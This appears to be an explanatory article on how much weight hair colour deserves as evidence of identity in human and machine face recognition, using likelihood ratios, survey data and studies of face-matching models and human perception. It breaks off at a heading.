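# Hair colour as evidence of identity in face recognition, and how to judge a model's recognition criteria

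## What a face recogniser compares, and what is in question

Face recognition means working out from images of faces who someone is, or whether two images show the same person. People do it with little effort when they know the person, and computer models now do it at passport gates, on phones and in police searches. Both depend on cues, which are properties of a face image that can count for or against two images showing the same person, such as the spacing of the eyes, the shape of the nose or the colour of the hair.

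Two photographs show the same woman, first with brown hair and later with hair dyed blonde. Somebody who has never met her must decide whether they show one woman or two. The difference in hair colour is easy to see, and it is some evidence of two women, since different women often differ in hair colour. But hair colour is a changeable cue, which means that, like hairstyle or a beard, it can differ between images of one person taken at different times. The question is how much the difference should count, and how much it does count when a person or a machine makes the comparison. The cues a recogniser uses, and the weight it gives each, make up its recognition criterion. Hair colour is a convenient cue for examining such a criterion because everybody knows how easily it changes.

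### From photograph to score

A machine's recognition criterion is hard to identify because no step of the computation deals specifically with hair. Systems have different components, but the order of the steps is fairly consistent. A detector first finds the face in the image. The system then locates a few landmarks on it (usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth), rotates and scales the image until these are in standard positions, and crops away the rest. In *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for finding missing people in crowds, the crop is 112 by 112 pixels. A crop of that size still includes enough hair for *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) to measure hairstyles by the share of the crop's pixels that show hair.

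A neural network next turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) calls this a "template". *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) traces how the data shrinks for a surveillance scene, from about two million pixel values to 12,544 pixels after alignment, 512 numbers after the network, and finally one number.

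Developers train the network on photographs of very many people, so that images of one person end up close together and images of different people far apart. ArcFace, a widely used model, is trained with an additive angular margin (Galdi, Mirabet Herranz and colleagues, 2023, *Explainability Protocol and Methods*). In effect, this margin penalises an image that lies only slightly nearer to its own person than to others. Developers don't specify which properties of a face the network should use, and none of the 512 numbers is labelled "nose" or "hair colour".

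To compare two faces, the system compares their embeddings, most often by the cosine of the angle between them. For embeddings $x$ and $y$, *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for camera surveillance, gives the usual formula:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only their directions matter. The similarity score $S$ lies between −1 and 1, and reaches 1 when the directions coincide. Once the system has found and aligned both faces, the dyed hair can affect the system's output only by changing this score.

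A face recogniser reports a match when the score exceeds a threshold. *City Sentinel* uses a threshold of 0.35 and *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* uses 0.72, although both compare ArcFace embeddings by cosine similarity. If the woman's two photographs scored 0.5, the first system would report a match and the second would not. This disagreement alone does not show that either system is wrong, because separately trained networks may produce scores on different scales, and the choice of threshold also depends on whether the operator would rather risk a false match or a missed one.

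Systems use the score in two ways. In verification, or one-to-one matching, a person claims an identity and the system compares a new image with the one on file, as at a passport gate. In search, or one-to-many matching, the system compares one image with a whole gallery and ranks the entries by score. The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates searches that apply a threshold, which it calls identification, from searches without one, which it calls investigation. An investigative search always returns candidates, however poor the resemblance, and a person then looks through them.

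A larger gallery tends to produce a more similar wrong match. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) searched police booking photographs for the best match to each of eight men after removing that man's own pictures, so the top candidate was always wrong. Its average similarity to the man was 0.181 in a gallery of 500 images, 0.249 in one of 5,000 and 0.406 in one of about 24,000. The last figure would exceed *City Sentinel*'s threshold if the two systems' scores are comparable, which nobody has checked. Police galleries can hold tens of millions of images.

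### Two errors and two sources of variation

Two images of the same person form a genuine pair, and two images of different people an impostor pair (the word implies no bad intent). A system can go wrong on either. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that it accepts at a threshold $T$, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that it rejects:

$$\mathrm{FMR}(T)=\frac{\text{impostor pairs with } S\ge T}{\text{all impostor pairs}},\qquad \mathrm{FNMR}(T)=\frac{\text{genuine pairs with } S<T}{\text{all genuine pairs}}$$

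Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so either figure means little without the other. Evaluators therefore usually fix one and report the other. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*, compared algorithms on visa photographs by their false non-match rate at a false match rate of one in a million. The trade-off in *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* is much worse, but the setting is harder. At a threshold of 0.72, the system found 81% of the genuine pairs in a small validation set that imitated crowd conditions, a false non-match rate of 19%.

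The brown-haired and the blonde photograph form a genuine pair. If the change of colour lowers their score below the threshold, the result is a false non-match. The National Academies list changes in appearance among the causes of such errors. Photographs of two women who use the same dye form an impostor pair with matching hair, and a model that treats hair colour as evidence of identity will give them a higher score, making a false match more likely.

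The two errors arise from two sources of variation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes recognition as a double problem, because people look different from each other (between-person variation) and the same person looks different on different occasions (within-person variation). A recogniser therefore has to tell people apart and also "tell people together". Engineers use other terms for the same distinction. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) examines sets of face images for "intra-class" variation, within one identity, and "inter-class" separability, between identities.

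A cue is most useful when it varies a lot between people and little within one person. Hair colour varies a lot between people, but it often varies within one person too, depending on the circumstances. Someone could easily dye their hair between two passport photographs taken ten years apart, but not between two frames taken a minute apart by the same camera. The likelihood ratio accounts for both kinds of variation. It is the probability of an observation if the images show the same person, divided by its probability if they show different people.

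### What people use, what models use, and what either should use

What people use to recognise faces, what models use and what either should use are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. Whether people or a successful model use hair therefore does not settle whether they should.

Argueta and colleagues had 104 students learn a suspect's face before viewing a photo lineup. Each student held one photograph of the suspect and sorted eight others, four of him and four of other men, into two piles. The students hesitated when the reference photograph showed him with braids and another showed him with a buzz cut, and the difference in hairstyle sometimes misled them into putting a photograph of him in the wrong pile. This observation is informal and comes without counts, so it doesn't show how heavily people rely on hairstyle, and even a precise count would not show whether they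 should.

Their behaviour also isn't evidence of how the model in the same study behaves. Argueta and colleagues write that ArcFace embeddings "are intended to emphasize stable facial characteristics", but this is a design aim, and whether the embeddings achieve it has to be measured.

*Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (2023) reports that the more two images differ in the amount of facial hair, the lower the similarity score a face recognition model gives them, both in genuine pairs (the same man) and in impostor pairs (two different men). The lower score helps to keep two men apart, but it also makes a man less likely to match his own earlier photograph. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the men the system is used on grow or shave off a beard between photographs, and on how much harm each kind of error does. Similarity scores alone don't provide either piece of information,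 or show whether a human examiner would react to the beard in the same way.

We also can't infer what recognisers do from what they should do. Argueta and colleagues ask whether police should instruct witnesses to attend to bone structure and facial geometry instead of hairstyle. Even if police should, the instruction would be worth giving only because witnesses do not already do this. Advice that suits a witness, who compares a photograph with a memory, also may not suit a machine, which compares two images.

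Using people as the standard for models has a further weakness. According to the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, deep networks are now reliably more accurate than most people at simple matching of unfamiliar faces. When such a network and a person disagree about hair, the person may well be wrong. Higher accuracy does not prove that the network has the better criterion, though, because a recogniser can be right very often and still give a cue the wrong weight.

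### Why high accuracy does not reveal the criterion

Accuracy measures how many answers a model gets right on a particular collection of pairs. Two models with different criteria have the same accuracy if the difference changes no answers in that collection. In an invented example, model A ignores hair, and model B computes the same score but subtracts 0.20 whenever the hair colours differ. Both use a threshold of 0.35.

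| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same woman, hair unchanged | 0.50, accepts | 0.50, accepts |
| Two women, little alike, hair differs | 0.10, rejects | −0.10, rejects |
| Same woman, hair dyed | 0.50, accepts | 0.30, rejects wrongly |
| Two women, much alike, hair differs | 0.40, accepts wrongly | 0.20, rejects |

Both models get a perfect score on a test made up of pairs like the first two. Pairs like the third, in which somebody's hair has changed, lower B's score. If a test includes lookalikes with different hair, as in the last row, and nobody in it has changed their own hair, B scores higher than the other model. Such a test cannot reveal that a model depends on hair, and may even favour one that does. Where people do dye their hair, B's rule could turn out to be a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the data a model was trained and tested on but fails under the conditions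 in which it is meant to work.

Something similar happens with real models and beards. In *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested fifteen models, made by combining five training methods with three sets of training images. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test of 6,000 image pairs, all fifteen scored between 99.73% and 99.82%, so their LFW scores give little reason to prefer one over another.

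Wu and colleagues then built a test of the same size, called Hadrian, from police booking photographs of men. In its genuine pairs, the man is clean-shaven in one picture and has a full beard in the other. In its impostor pairs, both men have full beards. Facial hair is therefore misleading in every pair. The fifteen scores on Hadrian ranged from 90.40% to 95.68%. The best and worst of these models had tied on LFW at 99.82%, with about 11 errors each. On Hadrian, they made about 259 and 576 errors respectively.

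The training images seem to have mattered more than the method. All five models trained on the Glint360K collection scored above 93.5% on Hadrian, and none of the other ten scored above 92.8%. LFW scores did not show this difference. Accuracy on Hadrian also differed between groups, which the average does not show. For the five models trained on a third collection, MS1MV2, accuracy was about 97% for African-American men and about 87% for white men.

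Wu and colleagues tested whether booking photographs are harder for these models than the web images on which developers train them. They used 6,000 pairs drawn from the same source without regard to facial hair, and all fifteen models scored between 99.78% and 99.85%. The source of the photographs is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the control included women and so differs from Hadrian in more than beards.

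It is uncertain how far this applies to hair colour. Wu and colleagues chose the pairings to be difficult, so the error rates don't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use. A full beard also hides the chin and much of the jaw, so a model could do badly on Hadrian for that reason alone, without giving the beard itself any weight. Dye hides no part of the face, so a drop in score after a change of hair colour alone would be easier to interpret.

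The best-known public evaluations are not designed to test for such a drop. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers NIST's verification results of March 2026, and the categories it names are based on type of photograph, head angle and years elapsed. One category compares mugshots taken at least twelve years apart. Many people's hair will have changed in that time, but the rest of the face will have aged too, and a single error rate cannot separate the two effects.

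Breaking error rates down by hair colour shows whose faces a model gets wrong, but not whether it uses hair colour as evidence of identity. *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021) reported such rates for ArcFace and for FaceNet, an older model. Both recognised grey-haired people better than others and black-haired people worse. ArcFace's result for blond hair depended on the threshold, with blond people faring better than others at a high false match rate and worse at a rate of one in 10,000. A model that did not use hair at all could produce the same pattern if grey-haired people were easier to recognise for some other reason, such as more deeply lined skin.

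## How much a matching hair colour is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability after an observation, determines how much weight hair colour deserves. For an observation $E$ it can be written with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid E)}{P(\text{different}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid \text{same})}{P(E\mid \text{different})}\times\frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}$$

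The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds that the images show one person before anyone considers the hair. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the images show one person, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. According to *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023), a survey of forensic methods, this ratio is the accepted quantitative way to express the strength of a face comparison in court.

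Let $s$ be the chance that one person's hair colour is the same in both images, and $c$ the chance that two different people share a colour. Then

$$\mathrm{LR}_{\text{match}}=\frac{s}{c},\qquad \mathrm{LR}_{\text{mismatch}}=\frac{1-s}{1-c}$$

As an illustration, take an invented population in which 50% of people have brown hair, 20% blond, 20% black and 10% some other colour, which counts here as a single category. Two people picked at random are both brown-haired with probability 0.5 × 0.5, and so on for the other colours, so $c = 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.34$. The ratios then depend on $s$:

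| Chance $s$ that one person's colour is unchanged | Match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.9 | 0.0015 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.61 |
| 0.34 | 1 | 1 |

For the woman photographed with brown and then with blonde hair, suppose the prior odds are even. If $s$ is 0.9, the mismatch lowers the probability that the photographs show one woman from 50% to 13%. If $s$ is 0.6, the probability falls only to 38%. It would be a mistake to ignore hair in either case, or to subtract the same amount from the score in both, as model B did in the earlier example.

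A match is weak evidence even when hair hardly ever changes, because $s/c$ cannot exceed $1/c$, which is 2.9 in this population. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, a match at $s = 0.9$ raises them to only 2.6 to 1,000. The strength of a mismatch has no such limit, and a mismatch is close to decisive when the colour could not have changed. *Soft biometrics systems*, by Dantcheva, Dugelay and Elia, shows that a system using only hair colour, classed as dark, grey or blond, identifies the right person out of twelve at most a quarter of the time on average.

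### The population decides what a match is worth

Now suppose that 95% of people have black hair and the other 5% share one other colour. Two strangers' hair then matches with probability $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, so a match is almost no evidence of identity. Its likelihood ratio is at most 1.1, even if nobody's hair ever changes. A mismatch is still evidence against identity, with a ratio of 0.21 when $s = 0.98$.

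These ratios are averages over colours. For a match on a particular colour, the ratio is the chance that a person with that colour keeps it between images, divided by the share of people who have it. In the population where 95% of people have black hair, the ratio is at most 1.05 for a match on black and could be as high as 20 for a match on the rare colour.

Surveys give values of $c$ for real populations. *Genome-wide study of hair colour in UK Biobank* covers about 343,000 white British people, of whom 41.1% reported light brown hair, 37.2% dark brown, 11.5% blond, 4.6% red and 4.2% black. *A large Canadian cohort provides insights into the genetic architecture* gives counts for nearly 13,000 Canadians in the same five categories. *Exploring Eye, Hair, and Skin Pigmentation in a Spanish Population* reports brown hair in 64.5% of its sample, black in 25.5%, blond in 9.7% and red in 0.3%.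 The table uses these shares and assumes $s$ is 0.9 throughout.

| Population and categories | $c$ | Match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian, five colours | 0.34 | 2.6 | 0.15 |
| White British, light and dark brown separate | 0.32 | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| White British, all brown hair together | 0.63 | 1.4 | 0.27 |
| Spanish, four colours | 0.49 | 1.8 | 0.20 |

The invented population is realistic, but the result depends heavily on the categories. Grouping all brown hair into one category halves the value of a match. But finer categories lower $s$, which reduces the evidence they add, because one person's hair changes more easily from light brown to dark brown than from brown to blond.

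A match on black hair shows the effect of the population more clearly. If a person has a 90% chance of keeping the colour, the match has a likelihood ratio of about 21 among the white British participants and 3.5 among the Spanish ones, though some of that gap may come from people labelling very dark brown hair differently. An examiner therefore has to choose which population's hair colours to count, and that population isn't always the suspect's own. *Forensic identification* (2012) compares two likelihood ratios for this kind of problem. One involves only the suspect, which keeps the strength of the evidence separate from the prior probabilities. The other has the advantage of falling when the feature is common in another group that the unknown person might come from, but it needs a prior probability for every group, and a court may not accept an expert's choice of priors as evidence.

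The survey figures also describe natural colour, which may differ from the colour a camera records. UK Biobank asked people who had gone grey for their earlier colour, according to *Genomic analysis of male puberty timing highlights shared genetic basis*.

### Time, greying and dye

The time between two images affects $s$, and it changes the strength of a mismatch as evidence much more than that of a match. When the interval is too short for anyone to change their hair, $s$ is almost 1, and a real difference in colour almost rules out that the images show the same person. Over longer intervals $s$ usually falls. If a person's earlier hair colour eventually predicts their later colour no better than it predicts a stranger's, $s$ equals $c$, and neither a match nor a mismatch is evidence about identity.

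Greying is common enough to matter from middle age. Acer, Arslantaş and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical and epidemiological characteristics and associated factors of hair graying*, surveyed 1,541 people aged 15 to 65 in Turkey and found that 69% had some grey hair, which began at about age 33 on average. In the Polish sample of *Exploring the possibility of predicting human head hair greying from DNA*, 14.3% of people aged 18 to 30 had grey hair, compared with 84.2% of those aged 40 or over.

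These surveys allow only a rough estimate of $s$, because they compare people of different ages on one occasion. *Clinical, epidemiological characteristics and associated factors of hair greying in Lagos, Nigeria* reports grey hair in 15 of 77 people in their thirties and 45 of 84 in their forties. The estimate assumes that these age groups represent the same people ten years apart, that grey hair stays grey, that nobody dyes it and that any grey shows in a photograph. The probability of having the same status, grey or not grey, in both decades is then 0.66 for one person, and the probability that two different people of those ages match is 0.48. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.4 for a match and 0.65 for a mismatch.

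The direction of the change matters too. Grey hair that appears only in the later photograph has a ratio of 0.79, which is very weak evidence against the photographs showing the same person. Grey hair that appears only in the earlier photograph has a ratio of zero, because the calculation assumes that greying never reverses. But the person may have dyed their hair between photographs, so the zero holds only if dye can be ruled out.

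That assumption is often false. *Mechanisms of impairment in hair and scalp induced by hair dyeing*, a review, gives estimates that 50–80% of women and 10% of men aged 40 and over in the United States and Europe have dyed their hair at some time. But whether someone has ever used dye is a poor guide to whether their hair colour differs between two photographs. In *Hair Dye and Relaxer Use among Cisgender Women*, a survey of women in two Kenyan counties, 31.1% had used permanent dye but only 17.6% were using it at the time. Dye can even raise $s$, because a woman who has used the same brown for twenty years looks more constant in photographs than one who has let her hair go grey. The values of 0.9 and 0.6 are therefore assumptions, and a better estimate would need dated photographs of the same people from the relevant population.

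### When someone has a reason to change

So far, hair has changed for reasons unconnected with the comparison, but a person may also change it to avoid being recognised. If such people keep their colour only 10% of the time, then with $c = 0.34$ a match has a ratio of 0.29 and a mismatch one of 1.4. A match is then evidence against identity and a mismatch is evidence for it, because strangers share a colour more often than these people keep theirs.

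A recogniser usually doesn't know who has a motive to disguise themselves. Suppose that one in ten same-person pairs involves somebody in disguise, and the rest keep their colour 90% of the time. The average $s$ is then 0.82. The ratio for a match falls from 2.6 to 2.4, while the ratio for a mismatch rises from 0.15 to 0.27. Even a small share of disguised people therefore makes different hair much weaker evidence that two images show different people.

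Impersonation affects $c$ instead. Someone using another person's passport can copy the hair in the photograph. If 95% of impersonators do so and $s$ is 0.9, a match is worth 0.95 and a mismatch 2, so matching hair gives no support to the claimed identity. All these rates are invented, and real ones would differ between, say, a family photo album and a border crossing. But where people have a strong motive to deceive, the ordinary frequencies of dyeing and of hair colours are the wrong numbers to use.

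### The recorded colour can be wrong

A recogniser compares recorded colours, which vary with the lighting and the camera. In *Bag of Soft Biometrics for Person Identification*, Dantcheva, Velardo and colleagues tested a program that sorted hair in photographs into black, brown, red, blond and grey. It was right 70% of the time. They also point out that surveillance cameras work under different lighting and differ in sensitivity to colour.

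An error rate of this size matters a great deal. Suppose that each image in the invented four-colour population gets the right label 70% of the time, with errors independent and spread evenly over the other three colours, and that $s$ is still 0.9 for the real colours. Two images of one person then receive the same label with probability 0.48, and images of two people with probability 0.28. The ratio for a match falls from 2.6 to 1.7, and the ratio for a mismatch rises from 0.15 to 0.72. Labelling errors alone have therefore removed most of the evidence in a difference of colour.

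Errors in practice are rarely independent. Two frames from one camera probably distort a person's hair colour in the same way, which keeps $s$ high, but a yellow lamp lighting two strangers can make their hair look alike, which raises $c$. Both probabilities therefore have to come from images taken under the same conditions as the ones being compared.

Dantcheva and colleagues recommend weighting a trait by how well it distinguishes people and how permanent it is, and they rate hair colour "medium" on both. A correctly estimated likelihood ratio already includes distinctiveness through $c$ and permanence through $s$, so reducing the weight further would count them twice. They also argue, more convincingly, that a smaller weight keeps the system from immediately rejecting the right person when a trait is measured wrongly. But if anyone has measured the error rate, it should also be included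 in the probabilities.

### What hair adds to the rest of the face

Nobody compares hair colour in isolation. If $h$ is the result of comparing the hair and $f$ the result of comparing the rest of the face, the combined ratio is

$$\frac{P(h,f\mid\text{same})}{P(h,f\mid\text{different})}=\frac{P(f\mid\text{same})}{P(f\mid\text{different})}\times\frac{P(h\mid f,\text{same})}{P(h\mid f,\text{different})}$$

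The last fraction is the weight a hair match should get. It depends on how often hair matches between strangers whose faces are already this similar, and they usually match more often than strangers in general. Hair colour varies with ancestry, for instance. *Genome-wide study of hair colour in UK Biobank* notes that red hair is more common and black hair less common in its sample than in southern European ones. Ancestry also affects skin tone and other visible features, so two people who share those features are more likely to share a hair colour. If this raises $c$ from 0.34 to 0.7 and $s$ stays at 0.9, a match is worth 1.3 instead of 2.6.

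Eyebrow colour shows why a recogniser should not treat related cues as independent. If eyebrows always had the same colour as the hair, a recogniser that treated the two as independent would multiply 2.6 by 2.6 and get about 7, although the second match added no information. Real eyebrows are more informative, because many people dye their hair and leave their eyebrows alone. If the blonde woman still has brown eyebrows, dye is a likely explanation, and the difference in hair colour from her earlier photograph should count for less.

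It is hard to say how strong these dependences are in general. Dantcheva and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.14 between hair colour and skin colour, and −0.20 between hair colour and eye colour, in a set of research photographs. Their method was designed for quantities such as height. Hair colours have no single natural order, so numbering them differently would change the result, and a value near zero does not show that hair and skin colour are independent.

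Jain, Nandakumar and Lu (2004), in *Integrating Faces, Fingerprints, and Soft Biometric Traits for User Recognition*, found that adding soft biometric traits improved recognition only if they complemented the main trait. If a similarity score already reflects the hair, comparing hair separately adds little.

### Gaussian models and Bayesian face matching

Colour categories treat dark blond and light brown as completely different. An alternative is to measure colour on a continuous scale, as *Genetic determinants of hair and eye colours* did with an instrument that gives one number for lightness and two for hue. For a single such number $x$, suppose that each person has a typical value and that each image departs from it by a random amount. Let both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, with variance $\sigma_b^2$ between people and $\sigma_w^2$ within one person. If two images differ by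 $d$, the likelihood ratio is

$$\mathrm{LR}(d)=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_w^2}}\;\exp\!\left[-\frac{d^2}{4}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_w^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2}\right)\right]$$

The square root is the ratio for perfect agreement, and the exponential reduces it as the difference grows. With $\sigma_b = 3$ and $\sigma_w = 1$, the ratio is 3.2 for perfect agreement and 0.09 for a difference of 4. If hair colour varies as much within a person as between people, so that $\sigma_w = 3$, the ratio is only 1.4 for perfect agreement. It is 1.1 for a difference of 4, which is very slight evidence that the two are the same person.

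Moghaddam, Jebara and Pentland (2000), in *Bayesian face recognition*, applied this idea to whole images. They subtracted one aligned face image from another, pixel by pixel, and asked whether the result looked more like a difference between two images of one person or between images of two people. They fitted one Gaussian to 74 differences of the first kind, reduced from thousands of pixel values to 10 main directions of variation, and another to 296 differences of the second kind, reduced to 30. Bayes' rule then gave the probability that both images showed the same person. On 76 test images the method found the right person 89.5% of the time, against 84% for eigenfaces, the standard method of the time, which measured the distance between compressed images. The gap is four images, so this test alone is weak evidence, although the method also came first in a larger US government competition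 in 1996.

Their model learned to use hair colour from its training pairs, without anyone specifying it. The main directions of variation between people included hair colour, facial hair and glasses, while those between images of the same person were mostly expression and lighting. The two images of each person were apparently taken in one session, too short a time for hair to change, so the model learned a very high $s$. That value would be far too high for photographs taken ten years apart.

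Probabilistic linear discriminant analysis, which Prince and Elder (2007), in *Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis for Inferences About Identity*, introduced, describes each image as a sum:

$$x=\mu+Fh+Gw+\epsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the average face, $h$ is a set of numbers that is the same in every image of one person, $w$ is a set that changes from image to image, and $\epsilon$ is leftover noise. The matrix $F$ turns $h$ into visible differences between people, and $G$ turns $w$ into visible differences between images of one person. The method learns both matrices from training images. To compare two images, it calculates how probable they are if they share one $h$ and if each has its own, averaging over all possible values of $h$ and $w$ rather than relying on a single estimate of who the person is. If people in the training images change their hair colour, $G$ can represent the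 change, and a difference in hair colour then counts less against a match. If nobody's hair colour changes, the model treats it as part of identity.

On a standard collection of 295 people, Prince and Elder's method misidentified one person, an error rate of 0.3%, compared with 11.5% for the method of Moghaddam and colleagues. The training images included earlier pictures of all 295 people, so this result does not show how well the method would do on strangers. In a separate experiment with 100 people who were not in the training images, the method still outperformed the five older ones they tried.

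In *Bayesian Face Revisited* (2012), Chen, Cao and colleagues identified a weakness in comparing faces by subtracting one image from the other. The difference in hair colour is zero whether both images show the same red or the same brown, yet a shared rare colour is stronger evidence of identity than a shared common one. In the one-number model with $\sigma_b = 3$ and $\sigma_w = 1$, a calculation that uses both values gives a likelihood ratio of 2.3 when both equal the average colour and about 13 when both are the same colour 6 units from the average. A calculation that uses only the difference gives 3.2 in both cases.

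Their method keeps both images. It treats each face $x$ as an identity part plus a within-person part, learns how much each of them varies, and obtains the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, up to a constant, as

$$r(x_1,x_2)=x_1^{\top}Ax_1+x_2^{\top}Ax_2-2x_1^{\top}Bx_2$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are computed from the two learned variances. The last term compares the two faces, and the first two adjust the result to each face separately. In one test on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the full formula was right 87.5% of the time. Setting $A$ equal to $B$, which reduces the formula to one based on the difference between the faces, lowered accuracy to about 84% or 85%. A better description of the faces and more training data raised the full method's accuracy to 92.4%. According to *When Face Recognition Meets with Deep Learning* (2015), the method was by then the most widely used of its kind for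 comparing features extracted by neural networks.

All three methods can take account of dependence between cues, since they learn how features vary together, but they assume Gaussian variation, which fits hair dye badly. Lu and Tang (2014) object that a single Gaussian is too simple for the range of ageing, make-up and hairstyles in real photographs. A person's hair colour usually changes only slightly between two images, but occasionally it changes completely. In the one-number model with $\sigma_b = 3$ and $\sigma_w = 1$, a difference of 8 has a likelihood ratio of about 0.000002. But if dye has made the second colour unrelated to the first in 10% of same-person pairs, the ratio for any difference is at least 0.1. Under the Gaussian model, the woman's blonde hair would be near-certain proof of a second woman, when it is only moderate evidence.

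## Which facial features people treat as defining an identity

Likelihood ratios measure how much weight hair colour deserves, but people may give it more or less. Researchers can test this by altering a feature in a photograph and asking people whether the result still shows the same person. In *Reverse engineering the face space*, Abudarham and Yovel (2016) did this with pictures of white men. They call a feature critical if replacing it makes people see a different person, and they count hair colour among the critical features.

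Abudarham and Yovel started from an older theory in which every face is a point in a "face space" with one dimension for each feature. Each person takes up a small region, since expression, lighting and age change how a face looks. Replacing a critical feature moves the face out of that person's region. The theory doesn't specify the dimensions, so they had to choose some and then find out which of them matter.

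### Twenty features on a hundred faces

They chose 20 features, including hair colour, hair length, lip thickness and the distance between the eyes. They then took 100 photographs from a research collection, all of men facing the camera without glasses or facial hair, and kept the hair and ears in the picture. Fifty-five students rated the features on a scale from −5 to +5. Each student rated four features on all 100 faces, so about 11 students rated each feature.

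Abudarham and Yovel averaged these ratings and rescaled them so that zero meant average for the 100 men. Each face became a list of 20 numbers, rather like a model's embedding except that every number has a known meaning. The distance between two faces $x$ and $y$ is the sum of their differences on all the features:

$$d(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{20}|x_i-y_i|$$

As a check, 20 other students rated how similar some of the faces looked, from 1 to 6. The ten closest pairs averaged 4.2 and the ten most distant pairs 1.76. The features therefore capture at least some of what makes two faces look alike, but a test that uses only the extremes is easy to pass.

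Abudarham and Yovel next measured how sensitive people are to each feature by measuring how far they agree about it. Another 36 people, recruited online, looked at two faces at a time and judged, for instance, which had the thicker lips. For each feature, Abudarham and Yovel correlated every rater's scores with every other rater's and took the median, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

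| Feature | Agreement, rating all the faces | Agreement, comparing two faces |
|---|---|---|
| Lip thickness | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Hair colour | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Eye colour | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Eye shape | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Hair length | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Eyebrow thickness | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Skin colour | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Eye distance | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Mouth size | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Abudarham and Yovel reason that a difference people can't judge consistently won't help them much in telling faces apart. That seems right, but agreement about a feature doesn't by itself show that people use it to identify someone. For example, everybody could agree on the colour of a man's shirt without using it to identify him.

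Agreement also depends on which faces people are rating. White men's hair ranges from blond to black, which makes it easy to put in order. If 95 of the 100 men had had black hair, raters would have had little to agree about. Abudarham and Yovel accept this, and expect that hair colour may not be a critical feature of Asian or African faces, where it varies little. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a match was almost worthless as evidence when nearly everyone had black hair. But that calculation also depended on the chance that one person's hair stays the same, which agreement between raters doesn't measure.

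### Replacing the features

To test whether people use these features for identity, Abudarham and Yovel copied features from one man's photograph onto another's. Participants saw the altered picture next to a second, unaltered photograph of the original man, so they couldn't simply match the two images detail by detail. They rated each pair from 1 (definitely the same person) to 6 (definitely different people). The perceptual distance is then

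$$p=\frac{C-S}{D-S}$$

where $C$ is the average rating for the pair with the altered face, $S$ the average for two unaltered photographs of that man, and $D$ the average for pairs of different men. A value of 0 means that the alteration made no difference, and 1 means that the two pictures looked as different as pictures of two men.

In a first experiment, researchers replaced between two and eleven features in each of 30 faces. Perceptual distance increased with how far the changes moved a face in the 20-feature space (a correlation of 0.72). Distances calculated from only the five features with the highest agreement predicted it nearly as well (0.62), but those calculated from the five with the lowest agreement barely predicted it.

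The main experiment tested 48 participants on the faces of 15 other men. In one version of each face, Abudarham and Yovel replaced the five high-agreement features (lip thickness, hair colour, eye colour, eye shape and eyebrow thickness) with values as far as possible from the originals. In a second version, they replaced the same five features with those of randomly chosen men. In the third, they replaced five low-agreement features (mouth size, eye distance, face proportion, skin colour and nose size), again with values as far as possible from the originals.

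| Features replaced | Distance moved in the 20-feature space | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Five high-agreement, opposite values | 24.1 | 1.03 |
| Five high-agreement, random values | 16.3 | 0.92 |
| Five low-agreement, opposite values | 20.8 | 0.47 |

The last two rows show that raters judged the low-agreement alterations to be larger in total than the random high-agreement ones, yet the low-agreement alterations had only half the effect on identity. People must have noticed the changes to the mouth, nose and proportions but given them less weight.

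People did give the low-agreement features some weight, though. Abudarham and Yovel describe these features as ones that do not change a face's identity, but a score of 0.47 is almost halfway from the same person to a different one. If two photographs of one man averaged 2 on the rating scale and photographs of different men averaged 5, a score of 0.47 would correspond to a rating of about 3.4, close to the middle of the scale. Critical and non-critical features are better understood as differing in how much weight people give them.

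The experiment doesn't show how much hair colour matters on its own. All five high-agreement features changed together, so the score of 1.03 applies to the whole set. Copying another man's hair also sometimes changed its length and the height of the forehead, both of which had high agreement scores of their own. The woman who dyes her brown hair blonde keeps the same hairline and may keep the same cut, so her change is much smaller than the one these participants saw.

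The unaltered pairs may also have encouraged people to rely on hair. Some were two photographs from a single session, between which a man's hair would hardly have changed. Abudarham and Yovel included these pairs partly to show participants what "same" and "different" looked like. Participants who learned from them had good reason, within this experiment, to treat different hair as strong evidence of a different man, much as Moghaddam and colleagues' model did.

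### Hair on famous faces

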